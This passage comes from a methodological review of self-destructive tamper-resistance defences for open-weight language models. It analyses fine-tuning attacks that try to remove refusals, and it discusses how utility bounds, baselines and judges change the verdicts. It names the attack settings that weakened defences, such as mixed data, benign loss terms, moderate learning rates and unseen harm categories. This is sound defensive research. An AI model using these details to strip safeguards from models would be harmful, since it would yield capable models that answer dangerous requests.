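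SEAM's harmful and benign gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposed. When Wang and colleagues projected them onto a plane for several parts of the network, the two groups lay more than 90 degrees apart, but exact opposition would be 180 degrees. An angle in a two-dimensional projection can also differ greatly from the angle between the full gradients. Wang and colleagues then added random noise to the attacker's gradients and found that the model still collapsed at a learning rate of 0.0001, which they take as evidence that the defence doesn't depend on precise alignment. But with billions of weights, random noise is almost at right angles to both gradients, so adding it is a very poor way to find an update that lowers both losses.

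The existence of such an update doesn't guarantee a successful attack. Both gradients change after every step, and a series of harmless-looking updates may stall while the model still refuses. Exactly opposed gradients wouldn't guarantee safety either, since they block only small updates from one set of weights. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that, in general, such a set of weights need not be the best available when the losses curve irregularly, as they do in neural networks. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether ordinary training finds a useful path.

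### Mixing harmful and ordinary data

Wang and colleagues mixed harmful pairs from BeaverTails with ordinary instructions from Alpaca and used the mixtures to attack Llama-2-7B at a learning rate of 0.00005. The table gives the results for three of the five mixtures.

| Harmful share | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 51.2% | 4.0 | 51.5% |
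| 5% | 27.5 | 53.2% | 5.5 | 52.6% |
| 20% | 76.6 | 51.5% | 9.5 | 50.8% |

When 20% of the training data was harmful, the undefended model became about as harmful as it did when trained on harmful data alone. The SEAM model's harmfulness stayed just under 10, far below the undefended model's.

The SEAM model kept essentially all its capability and still mostly refused harmful requests, which is what an anchoring defence aims for. Collapse therefore does not explain the result. Wang and colleagues describe a "graceful utility degradation" that grows with the share of harmful data, but the model's five capability scores lie within two points of each other and show no steady decline.

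The ordinary examples may even have helped the model keep refusing. In the worked example, a batch with 20% harmful data gives the benign gradient four times the weight of the harmful one. The harmful loss then stays the same, and it rises if the harmful share is smaller. SEAM's coupling could have had the same effect here, with training on the ordinary examples cancelling much of what the model learned from the harmful ones. If so, a larger harmful share would be a harder test, but the experiment didn't go above 20%.

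It also uses a learning rate at which harmful data alone damages the SEAM model without collapsing it. A rate of 0.0001 matters more, because the experiments with weaker coupling suggest that refusals would fail there if the model didn't collapse first. Adding ordinary data might prevent the collapse at that rate, but the published mixtures don't show whether it would also protect the refusals or leave the attacker with a harmful, capable model.

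### Adding a benign term to the attack

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the harmful data and the learning rate of 0.00005 but changed what the attack minimises:

attack loss = harmful loss + λ × loss on ordinary instructions

When the researchers raised λ from 0 to 0.20, the SEAM model's harmfulness rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and its capability from 42.7% to 44.6%. The undefended model's harmfulness fell from 77.5 to 65.7. None of these attacks compromised the SEAM model by the researchers' criterion, but both of its scores moved in the attacker's favour, and its harmfulness was close to the limit when the experiment ended.

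The weights were probably too small to protect the model's abilities. In the worked example, the benign loss rises when the benign gradient's weight is below 1. The real threshold depends on unknown gradient lengths, but the SEAM model finished about six points below its original capability. The two experiments cover benign weights up to 0.2 and from roughly 4 upwards, but not the range between, where both losses fall in the example.

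The SEAM model's harmfulness scores are oddly similar in the two experiments. At the four non-zero settings, they were 5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.5 with mixed data and 5.5, 5.5, 9.1 and 9.4 with the benign term. The capability scores and the undefended model's scores differ between the experiments, as expected. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error, and I would put less weight on both rows until someone repeats the tests.

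A more direct attack gave stronger evidence for SEAM. Wang and colleagues tried to undo the coupling during harmful training by adding a term that pushed the two gradients back towards agreement. Harmfulness did not exceed 8.2 at any of the five learning rates, and the model collapsed at a learning rate of 0.00008, lower than in the ordinary attack. They suggest that the loss surface is too irregular for an attacker to retrace the path that the defence training took to the trap.

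### Harm categories the defence has not seen

A developer can't anticipate every kind of harmful request, so Wang and colleagues built a SEAM model using seven of the 14 BeaverTails categories and attacked it with examples from the other seven.

| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 27.1 | 51.9% | 11.7 | 49.7% |
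| 0.00005 | 78.5 | 50.2% | 1.5 | 47.7% |
| 0.00008 | 79.2 | 49.1% | 0.0 | 37.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.6 | 48.8% | 0.0 | 33.7% |
| 0.0002 | 77.5 | 48.9% | 0.0 | 26.6% |

The gentlest attack succeeded by the thresholds the researchers set (10 for harmfulness and 30% for capability). They still conclude that SEAM remains effective in unseen domains. That is a reasonable practical conclusion for these five attacks, since the harmfulness score of 11.7 is modest and less than half the undefended model's. But the attack's success contradicts the claim that every attack ends in refusal or collapse, and it happened at the learning rate where one would expect the refusals to be safest.

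More training on unfamiliar data at that rate could eventually have made the model collapse, but it might have become considerably more harmful first. In separate runs with familiar categories and even lower rates, the SEAM model's capability eventually fell to about 25%, so the trap can work slowly.

The trap also seems somewhat weaker on unfamiliar data. At 0.0001, capability fell to 33.7%, compared with 25.8% when the defence had trained on all the categories. The model still seems to have mostly stopped giving coherent answers, since its harmfulness score was zero and the intact model scores about 4 while refusing normally.

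The ordinary data used to build the trap seems to matter less. When Wang and colleagues replaced Alpaca with MathQA, a collection of mathematics problems, harmful training at a learning rate of 0.0001 still reduced general capability to 26.3%. At 0.00005, however, harmfulness reached 9.4, compared with 3.1 with Alpaca. They didn't test the MathQA version against a mixed-data attack. In their mixed-data tests, the attacker's ordinary data came from the same collection as the defender's, so the coupling should be strongest there.

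### Outside tests with different data

No independent study appears to have varied the share of harmful data against a self-destructive defence while keeping the rest of the attack fixed. Kuo and colleagues came closest with their mixed-data attack on SEAM. The attack's success is hard to reconcile with the low scores in the table of mixtures, but their version of the defence was trained differently, which could explain the discrepancy.

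Hossain and colleagues attacked SDD with several kinds of harmful data, including multilingual examples, examples with a hidden trigger and examples in an altered style. Some of these methods were designed to hide a little harmful material in a harmless dataset. For these, Hossain and colleagues used only harmful data, since nobody inspects what the owner of a downloaded model trains it on. SDD did poorly against the attacks, but the results don't isolate the effect of the data, because the automated search also changed the training settings.

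Zloczower and colleagues used no benign data in their attacks, and Chen and colleagues varied only the number of harmful examples when they tested SDD. Yi and colleagues attacked CTRAP with mixed data and report a consistently robust defence on Qwen2-7B, but they designed CTRAP themselves.

Repetition matters here as well as independence, and Wang and colleagues report no spread across repeated runs for their data experiments. Zhang (2025) found in *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that the same attack on TAR could succeed from one initialisation and fail from another, which matches Qi and colleagues' reruns.

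### Trying to repair a collapsed model

Collapse would be only a temporary obstacle if more training could easily restore the model. Wang and colleagues took a defended Llama-2-7B that had collapsed under the attack at 0.0001 and trained it for 50 epochs on 10,000 examples. They tried ordinary data, harmful data and an even mixture of the two.

| Model | Harmfulness | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Original, undefended | 5.0 | 51.6% |
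| Collapsed | 0.0 | 24.5% |
| After ordinary data | 0.0 | 25.5% |
| After harmful data | 0.1 | 24.9% |
| After mixed data | 0.1 | 25.8% |

None of the three attempts restored any measurable ability. The damage is therefore more than a pattern of bad output that a little retraining can correct. The repair made 50 passes through 10,000 examples, or 500,000 example presentations, compared with 1,000 in the default attack. By this measure the repair was 500 times as long, although Wang and colleagues put the increase at 50 times.

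From this they infer that full restoration may cost about as much as training a model from scratch, and that typical attackers could not afford it. The experiment shows only that one recipe failed, with one optimiser, one learning rate and one collapsed model, which is too little to support that estimate. Half a million presentations of short examples is a tiny fraction of the original pretraining, so the cost of a successful repair could fall anywhere in the enormous range between the cost of the failed one and that of a new model.

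The result with harmful data raises another doubt. Even a model with no general knowledge should learn to imitate some of its training answers after seeing them 50 times, and a classifier that reacts to words like "sure" should score imitations of harmful answers well above 0.1. Perhaps the training was stuck and the model learned almost nothing. If so, the result depends more on the chosen settings than on how much knowledge the collapse destroyed. The loss on the repair data would help distinguish these explanations, but Wang and colleagues report only the final scores.

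The effort needed for repair hardly matters to an attacker who still has the original weights. Repair would matter more for a partly damaged model that had already begun to comply, such as the defended Llama-3.1-8B after one of the earlier attacks. If ordinary training restored that model's abilities without bringing back its refusals, the attacker could use the damaged copy. The repair experiment didn't test this because it started from a completely collapsed model.

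## How scoring rules treat collapsed and damaged models

Researchers can run the same attacks on the same defended model and disagree about whether the defence held, because they count damaged models differently. Wang and colleagues published five attacks on a version of Llama-3.1-8B defended with SEAM. The highest harmfulness score is 16.0 if every run counts, 12.6 if only models with a capability score above 30% count, and 6.6 if only models that lost at most a tenth of their original capability score count.

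### Near-perfect safety from a broken model

A broken model can get the same WMDP score as one that lacks only hazardous knowledge, which made some of TAR's results hard to interpret. Neither model would help much with biology, but the one that lacks only hazardous knowledge is still useful to other users and is more likely to score low again in the next attack.

In *TAMPERTEST*, a framework for testing models throughout an attack, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) trained eleven models on harmful data for 500 steps and tested each one every 100 steps. They defined safety as the share of WMDP biology questions that a model got wrong, and capability as its average accuracy on three general tests. Over the whole attack, a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with TAR averaged 0.917 for safety, which looks almost ideal on its own, but 0.144 for capability.

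The safety score of 0.917 is too high for a model that merely lacks knowledge. Guessing would get a quarter of the questions right and give a safety score of 0.75, but this model got only about 8% right. It probably often gave no valid answer, which this measure counts as safe. Its capability score is also lower than guessing would produce.

In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the TAR model gave no answer letter in 22% of its MMLU-Pro responses before any attack. Using a language model to grade the full responses raised its score from 18% to 24%, still far below the 40% or more that the other defended versions reached.

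### High harmfulness scores from poor answers

A damaged model can also get a high harmfulness score. In one experiment, researchers retrained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had taught to imitate its reasoning model, R1. After one attack, the model refused only 1.7% of harmful requests and scored over 93% on StrongREJECT. But the researchers read its answers and found that it no longer reasoned before answering and that the answers were considerably worse. They instead highlighted a lower-scoring attack that left the model in better condition, after checking that the model's answers after that attack were usually detailed.

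An answer can be specific and convincing enough to score highly on StrongREJECT and still be wrong. The Qwen3-8B model that lost most of its ability when Hossain and colleagues searched for harmfulness alone is a more extreme case. Neither this model nor the DeepSeek model had a self-destructive defence, so the attacks must have caused the damage.

A model can also score lower on harmfulness, and look safer than it is, because it is less capable. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of requests). The small model's answers were less specific and less convincing. A defence that made a model worse at everything could make it look safer in the same way.

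The choice of judge also affects the scores. Hossain and colleagues scored their attacks once with GPT-4o-mini, which followed written marking instructions, and once with a small model trained to predict such marks. One defence they tested, CRL, tries to prevent detailed harmful answers by making the model's internal activations for different harmful prompts more alike. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the CRL model and the undefended Llama both averaged 0.85 after malicious attacks. With the small judge, CRL averaged 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76, which would suggest that CRL helps slightly. Zloczower and colleagues also used a small trained judge, so their StrongREJECT scores are not directly comparable with those from GPT-4o-mini.

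### A limit on lost ability

A utility bound excludes attacks that cost the model too much capability. If C₀ is the capability score before the attack, C is the score afterwards and d is the largest permitted relative loss, an attack counts only if:

C ≥ (1 − d) × C₀

Hossain and colleagues set d at 10%. Qwen3-8B started at 59%, so an attacked copy counts only if it scores at least 53.1%, which excludes the copy that fell to 18%.

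A looser limit on damage allows more attacks, so the highest harmfulness score cannot fall. When Hossain and colleagues raised the limit to 20%, harmfulness rose further, especially for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. An attacker who accepts somewhat more damage to these two models can therefore make them considerably more harmful.

No single limit suits every attacker, and Hossain and colleagues themselves allow that some attacks may not require retained ability.

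The same percentage also allows different amounts of damage on different tests. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test effectively starts from the guessing level, g, so a more comparable measure is the share of the margin over guessing that the model has lost:

share of margin lost = (C₀ − C) / (C₀ − g)

The SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B started at 55.2% on tests where guessing scores about 25%. If a model may lose up to 10% of its starting score, this one can lose 5.5 points, which is 18% of its margin over guessing. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores about 10%, the same limit allows Qwen3-8B to lose only 12% of its margin.

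### Choosing the baseline

A relative bound also needs a starting point, which matters a great deal when the defence has already made the model worse. Hossain and colleagues measure the loss from the defended model's score before the attack. The TAR model started at about 18% on MMLU-Pro, so the attacked copy has to keep only about 16%. The damaged Qwen3-8B also scored 18%, and they describe compromised models of that kind as unlikely to help an attacker. Their rule disqualifies the attack on Qwen3-8B at that score but would accept an attack on TAR with the same score.

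If the minimum had instead been based on the undefended Llama's score of about 45%, it would have been 40.5%, and the TAR model would have failed the requirement before any attack.

Comparing the attacked model with the released model shows whether an attacker can remove the refusals without doing much further damage, while comparing it with the undefended model shows whether the attacker ends up with about the same capability. A developer can score well on the second comparison by releasing a bad model, so readers also need to know how much ability the defence removed before any attack.

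Low baselines also make sampling error more important. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions, and the TAR model got about 101 of them right. The bound allows a drop of ten correct answers, but the standard error at that accuracy is about nine. Asking the same questions before and after an attack reduces the noise, but a few lucky or unlucky answers could still decide whether a run counts.

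The bound means almost nothing for models at the very bottom of the scale. In the same study, T-Vaccine reduced the MMLU-Pro accuracy of two Llama-3 models to between 7% and 9%, around or below the guessing level, so a further 10% loss would be less than one point. But after malicious attacks, these models averaged at least 0.70 on StrongREJECT. The attacks may have restored some ability, or MMLU-Pro may have understated it from the start. The T-Vaccine version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct usually copied an example from the test prompt, stopped early or answered wrongly, and only the wrong answers are clear evidence of missing knowledge.

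### SEAM on four more models

Wang and colleagues' main results are for Llama-2-7B, but they also defended four newer models and attacked each at the same five learning rates. The table shows all the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Learning rate | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: capability | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 6.7 | 55.2% | 30.7 | 61.5% |
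| 0.00002 | 6.6 | 52.9% | 73.2 | 61.6% |
| 0.00005 | 12.6 | 35.5% | 78.0 | 61.3% |
| 0.00008 | 0.0 | 31.1% | 78.4 | 59.2% |
| 0.0001 | 16.0 | 26.6% | 79.4 | 57.7% |
| 0.0002 | 0.0 | 26.0% | 78.2 | 57.0% |

Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised when its harmfulness score is above 10 and its capability is above 30%. One attack on the SEAM model met that criterion, at a learning rate of 0.00005. Without the capability requirement, the worst result is a harmfulness score of 16.0 at a learning rate of 0.0001, from a model whose capability had fallen almost to the level of guessing.

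If an attack may reduce the capability score by at most 10% from 55.2%, the attacked model must still score at least 49.7%. Only the mildest attack meets this limit, so the highest harmfulness score that counts is 6.6, slightly lower than before the attack. A 20% limit gives the same result. The attack that scored 12.6 would count only if the limit were raised to about 36%. The undefended model reaches 79.4 within a 10% limit.

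A strict utility bound therefore favors SEAM more than the other rules do, because it excludes badly damaged models and SEAM is designed to damage the model. Hossain and colleagues compensate for this strictness by searching 40 combinations of settings, while this experiment has only five. Between learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.00005, the SEAM model lost 17 points of capability and began to comply slightly more often. A finer search in that range might find a more harmful model that still meets the bound.

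The next table applies the same rules to all five SEAM models. Each harmfulness score is the highest from the five attacks.

| Model | Attacks that meet Wang and colleagues' criterion | SEAM, no bound | SEAM, 10% bound | Undefended, 10% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | 52.5 | 6.8 | 75.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 9.6 | 7.2 | 79.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 78.9 |
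| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 16.0 | 6.6 | 79.4 |

Without a bound, SEAM seems to have done far worse on Qwen2.5-3B than on any other model. By Wang and colleagues' criterion, however, it succeeded on Qwen2.5-3B and failed on the two Llama-3 models. Under a 10% bound, it did about equally well on all four newer models.

The 52.5 for Qwen2.5-3B comes from the harmful-sounding but incapable run mentioned earlier. Wang and colleagues say that answers become uninformative even when the harmfulness score is high. But they published sample answers and a second set of ratings, by GPT-4o, only for Llama-2, where the SEAM model's harmfulness score never exceeded 5.5 in those attacks. A few answers from the Qwen model would be much better evidence for their claim.

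Fixed cut-offs also exaggerate small differences. One attack on the SEAM version of Qwen2.5-7B left it with a harmfulness score of 9.6 and a capability score of 50.6%. Two of the long, slow attacks on Llama-2 left it with harmfulness scores of 9.7 and 9.9 and capability around 40%. None of these attacks counts as a compromise, but all three would if the harmfulness cut-off were 9 instead of 10. A difference of less than one point probably doesn't matter to an attacker.

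### What the undefended controls add

At a learning rate of 0.00005, the undefended Llama-3.1-8B lost 0.2 points of capability and the SEAM version lost 19.7, so SEAM caused nearly all of the loss. Comparison with an undefended model matters more at higher learning rates. At 0.0002, the undefended Qwen2.5-7B lost 9.7 points and the SEAM version lost 40.4, so roughly a quarter of the SEAM model's loss might have happened without the defence.

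The controls also help us judge how serious the two compromises were. Before any attack or defense, all four newer models had harmfulness scores between 26 and 38. Both compromised SEAM models were less harmful and much less capable than their unmodified versions. The compromised Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.6 for harmfulness and 35.5% for capability, compared with 30.7 and 61.5% for the unmodified model. The compromised Llama-3.2-3B scored 17.5 and 40.4%, compared with 26.4 and 54.8%.

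An attacker who could get the ordinary versions would therefore have gained nothing from these two attacks. This counts in SEAM's favour, but the published threshold of 10 obscures it. The result also means that SEAM's training made these models refuse much more reliably than they did originally, independently of any trap. Further tuning of the attacks might still have produced more harmful models.

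SEAM also lowered Llama-3.1-8B's capability before any attack, from 61.5% to 55.2%, a relative loss of just over 10%. If a 10% bound used the model without SEAM as its baseline, even the unattacked SEAM model would fall slightly short.

Sample answers need a comparison for the same reason. Hossain and colleagues read ten answers from each of eight undefended models before and after a LoRA attack. They classed twelve answers as incoherent before the attack and one afterwards. Most of the twelve came from two models, a Mistral base model and a version of Qwen3-4B. Someone who added a defence to either model and read only its answers after an attack might blame the defence for incoherence that the original model already had.

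### Partly damaged models

The rules differ most on models that have lost some of their ability but remain usable. In the longer attacks by Zloczower and colleagues, for example, the harmfulness of the CTRAP version of Zephyr rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while its capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501. That is a relative capability loss of 12.7%, so the attack fails if the rule allows a 10% loss and succeeds if it allows 20%. If we count only the margin over guessing, the loss is about 23%, and the attack fails under both limits.

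It would be odd to call this a successful defence, because many attackers would be satisfied with the attacked model. It still answered about half the questions correctly, twice as many as guessing would, and its answers to harmful requests scored fairly high for usefulness.

The ordinary Zephyr had a capability score of 0.664. The CTRAP version scored 0.090 lower on release, and the attack lowered its score by another 0.073. The defence therefore caused more than half of the gap between the ordinary model and the attacked one, and honest users would have had that part of the loss too.

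Although VAA is an anchoring defence, the Qwen3 model it protected ended the attack close to collapse, with its capability down from 0.455 to 0.255. Its harmfulness had peaked partway through the attack. The final model fails any reasonable utility bound, but the copy from the peak might pass. That copy would need a capability score of at least 0.41 if the bound allowed a 10% drop, or 0.364 if it allowed 20%. We can't tell from the final model's score whether the earlier copy met either threshold.

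"Partial damage" covers very different results, and anyone deciding whether to rely on the defence would want to know which occurred. The CTRAP model lost less than a quarter of its margin over guessing and became very harmful. The SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B lost about two thirds of its margin at a learning rate of 0.00005 and became only slightly more harmful.

### Do general tests measure the ability an attacker needs?

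A utility bound is only as good as the test used to measure utility. MMLU-Pro tracks general skills such as conversation and coding reasonably well.

MMLU-Pro is a worse guide to biology and other hazardous subjects. Across the 48 combinations of model and attack that Hossain and colleagues compared, WMDP scores moved in the same direction as MMLU-Pro but by smaller amounts. Scores on LAB-Bench, which tests practical biology research skills such as designing protocols and interpreting figures, showed no correlation with MMLU-Pro. One possible reason is that small models do so badly on LAB-Bench that their scores can't fall much further. Another is that an attack can damage general knowledge while leaving some specialised skills intact. In that case, a bound based on MMLU-Pro would exclude a model that was still useful for the task the developer feared.

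This matters most for models like the partly damaged SEAM and CTRAP ones, and much less for models that have collapsed completely, since a model that can't write a sentence can't explain a laboratory procedure.

Across the same 48 combinations, changes in harmfulness (StrongREJECT) and ability (MMLU-Pro) scores had a correlation of −0.39, so models that became more harmful had only a loose tendency to lose more ability. Hossain and colleagues conclude that neither kind of score can substitute for the other.

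The best measure would be the attacked model's performance on the harmful task itself, as in Henderson and colleagues' experiments with biographies. For dangerous technical subjects, researchers could more safely give the model harmless tasks that require similar skills and have specialists check whether its answers would work. This is more expensive than a multiple-choice test, but they would need to do it only for the few attacked models that look both harmful and reasonably capable.

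### Scoring the whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed point out that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails after 50, even if both end up in the same state. At each test during an attack, they compute:

tamper resistance score = safety × capability

The tamper resistance integral combines these scores over the whole attack. It is defined as the area under the curve, but the published values are all below 1, so they must be averages over the length of the attack.

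Multiplying the safety and capability scores at each test prevents a model from getting credit for being safe at one time and capable at another. Suppose a model is capable but unsafe for the first half of an attack (safety 0.30, capability 0.70) and broken for the second half (safety 0.75, capability 0.25). Its average safety is 0.525 and its average capability is 0.475, which multiply to 0.249. Multiplying the scores within each half first gives 0.21 and 0.1875, which average to 0.199.

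The TAR model came last of the eleven despite its very high safety score, so this measure does not count a broken model as a safe one. Dahlgren and Muhamed report its result as 0.145 in one place and 0.161 in another, but both are below the next lowest result, 0.194.

However, this scoring rule penalises self-destructive defences. If harmful training made a model collapse immediately and completely, it would guess on every test, with a safety score of 0.75 and a capability score of 0.25, giving a tamper resistance score of about 0.19. The undefended Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 0.316, so a self-destructive defence that worked perfectly would rank well below having no defence. This is because Dahlgren and Muhamed chose to call a model tamper resistant only if its general capabilities survive the attack mostly intact, which is the opposite of what supporters of self-destructive defences want.

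Averages also hide when the model is most useful to an attacker. Suppose a model is tested six times during an attack and its capability stays at 0.65, while its safety is 0.75 in five tests and 0.35 in the other. This drop lowers the average tamper resistance score only from 0.49 to 0.44, even though the attacker now has a capable copy with the hazardous knowledge. Such brief changes are possible, since Dahlgren and Muhamed observed temporary recoveries during attacks. Tests every 100 steps could also miss a brief drop in safety near the start, which the closely spaced early checkpoints of Zloczower and colleagues are more likely to catch.

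The ranking also shows why a defended model should be compared with an undefended version of the same model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal activations during training, scored 0.321. The undefended baseline scored 0.316, but it was Llama 3.1, a newer model. Each test also had only 100 questions, so a difference of 0.005 is far too small to show that the defence helped, although Dahlgren and Muhamed describe the defended model as outperforming the baseline.

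Whole-attack curves are still useful if researchers publish both scores at every checkpoint. Readers can then find the most harmful checkpoint that meets their own capability requirement, without relying on an average or someone else's cut-off.

### What to report for each defence

A published test of a self-destructive defence should give readers enough information to apply any of these rules themselves:

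- the harmfulness and capability of the ordinary and the defended model before any attack;
- both scores for every attack and saved checkpoint, including collapsed ones;
- the results of the same attacks, with the same amount of tuning, on an undefended copy of exactly the same model;
- the utility bound, its baseline, and the highest harmfulness score under at least one looser bound;
- the guessing level and number of questions for each capability test, with the share of answers in an invalid format;
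- the exact judge behind the harmfulness scores, and sample answers from the highest-scoring attacks;
- a test of skills close to the harmful task, at least for partly damaged models;
- the number of settings and random seeds tried, and the computing used, including failed attempts.
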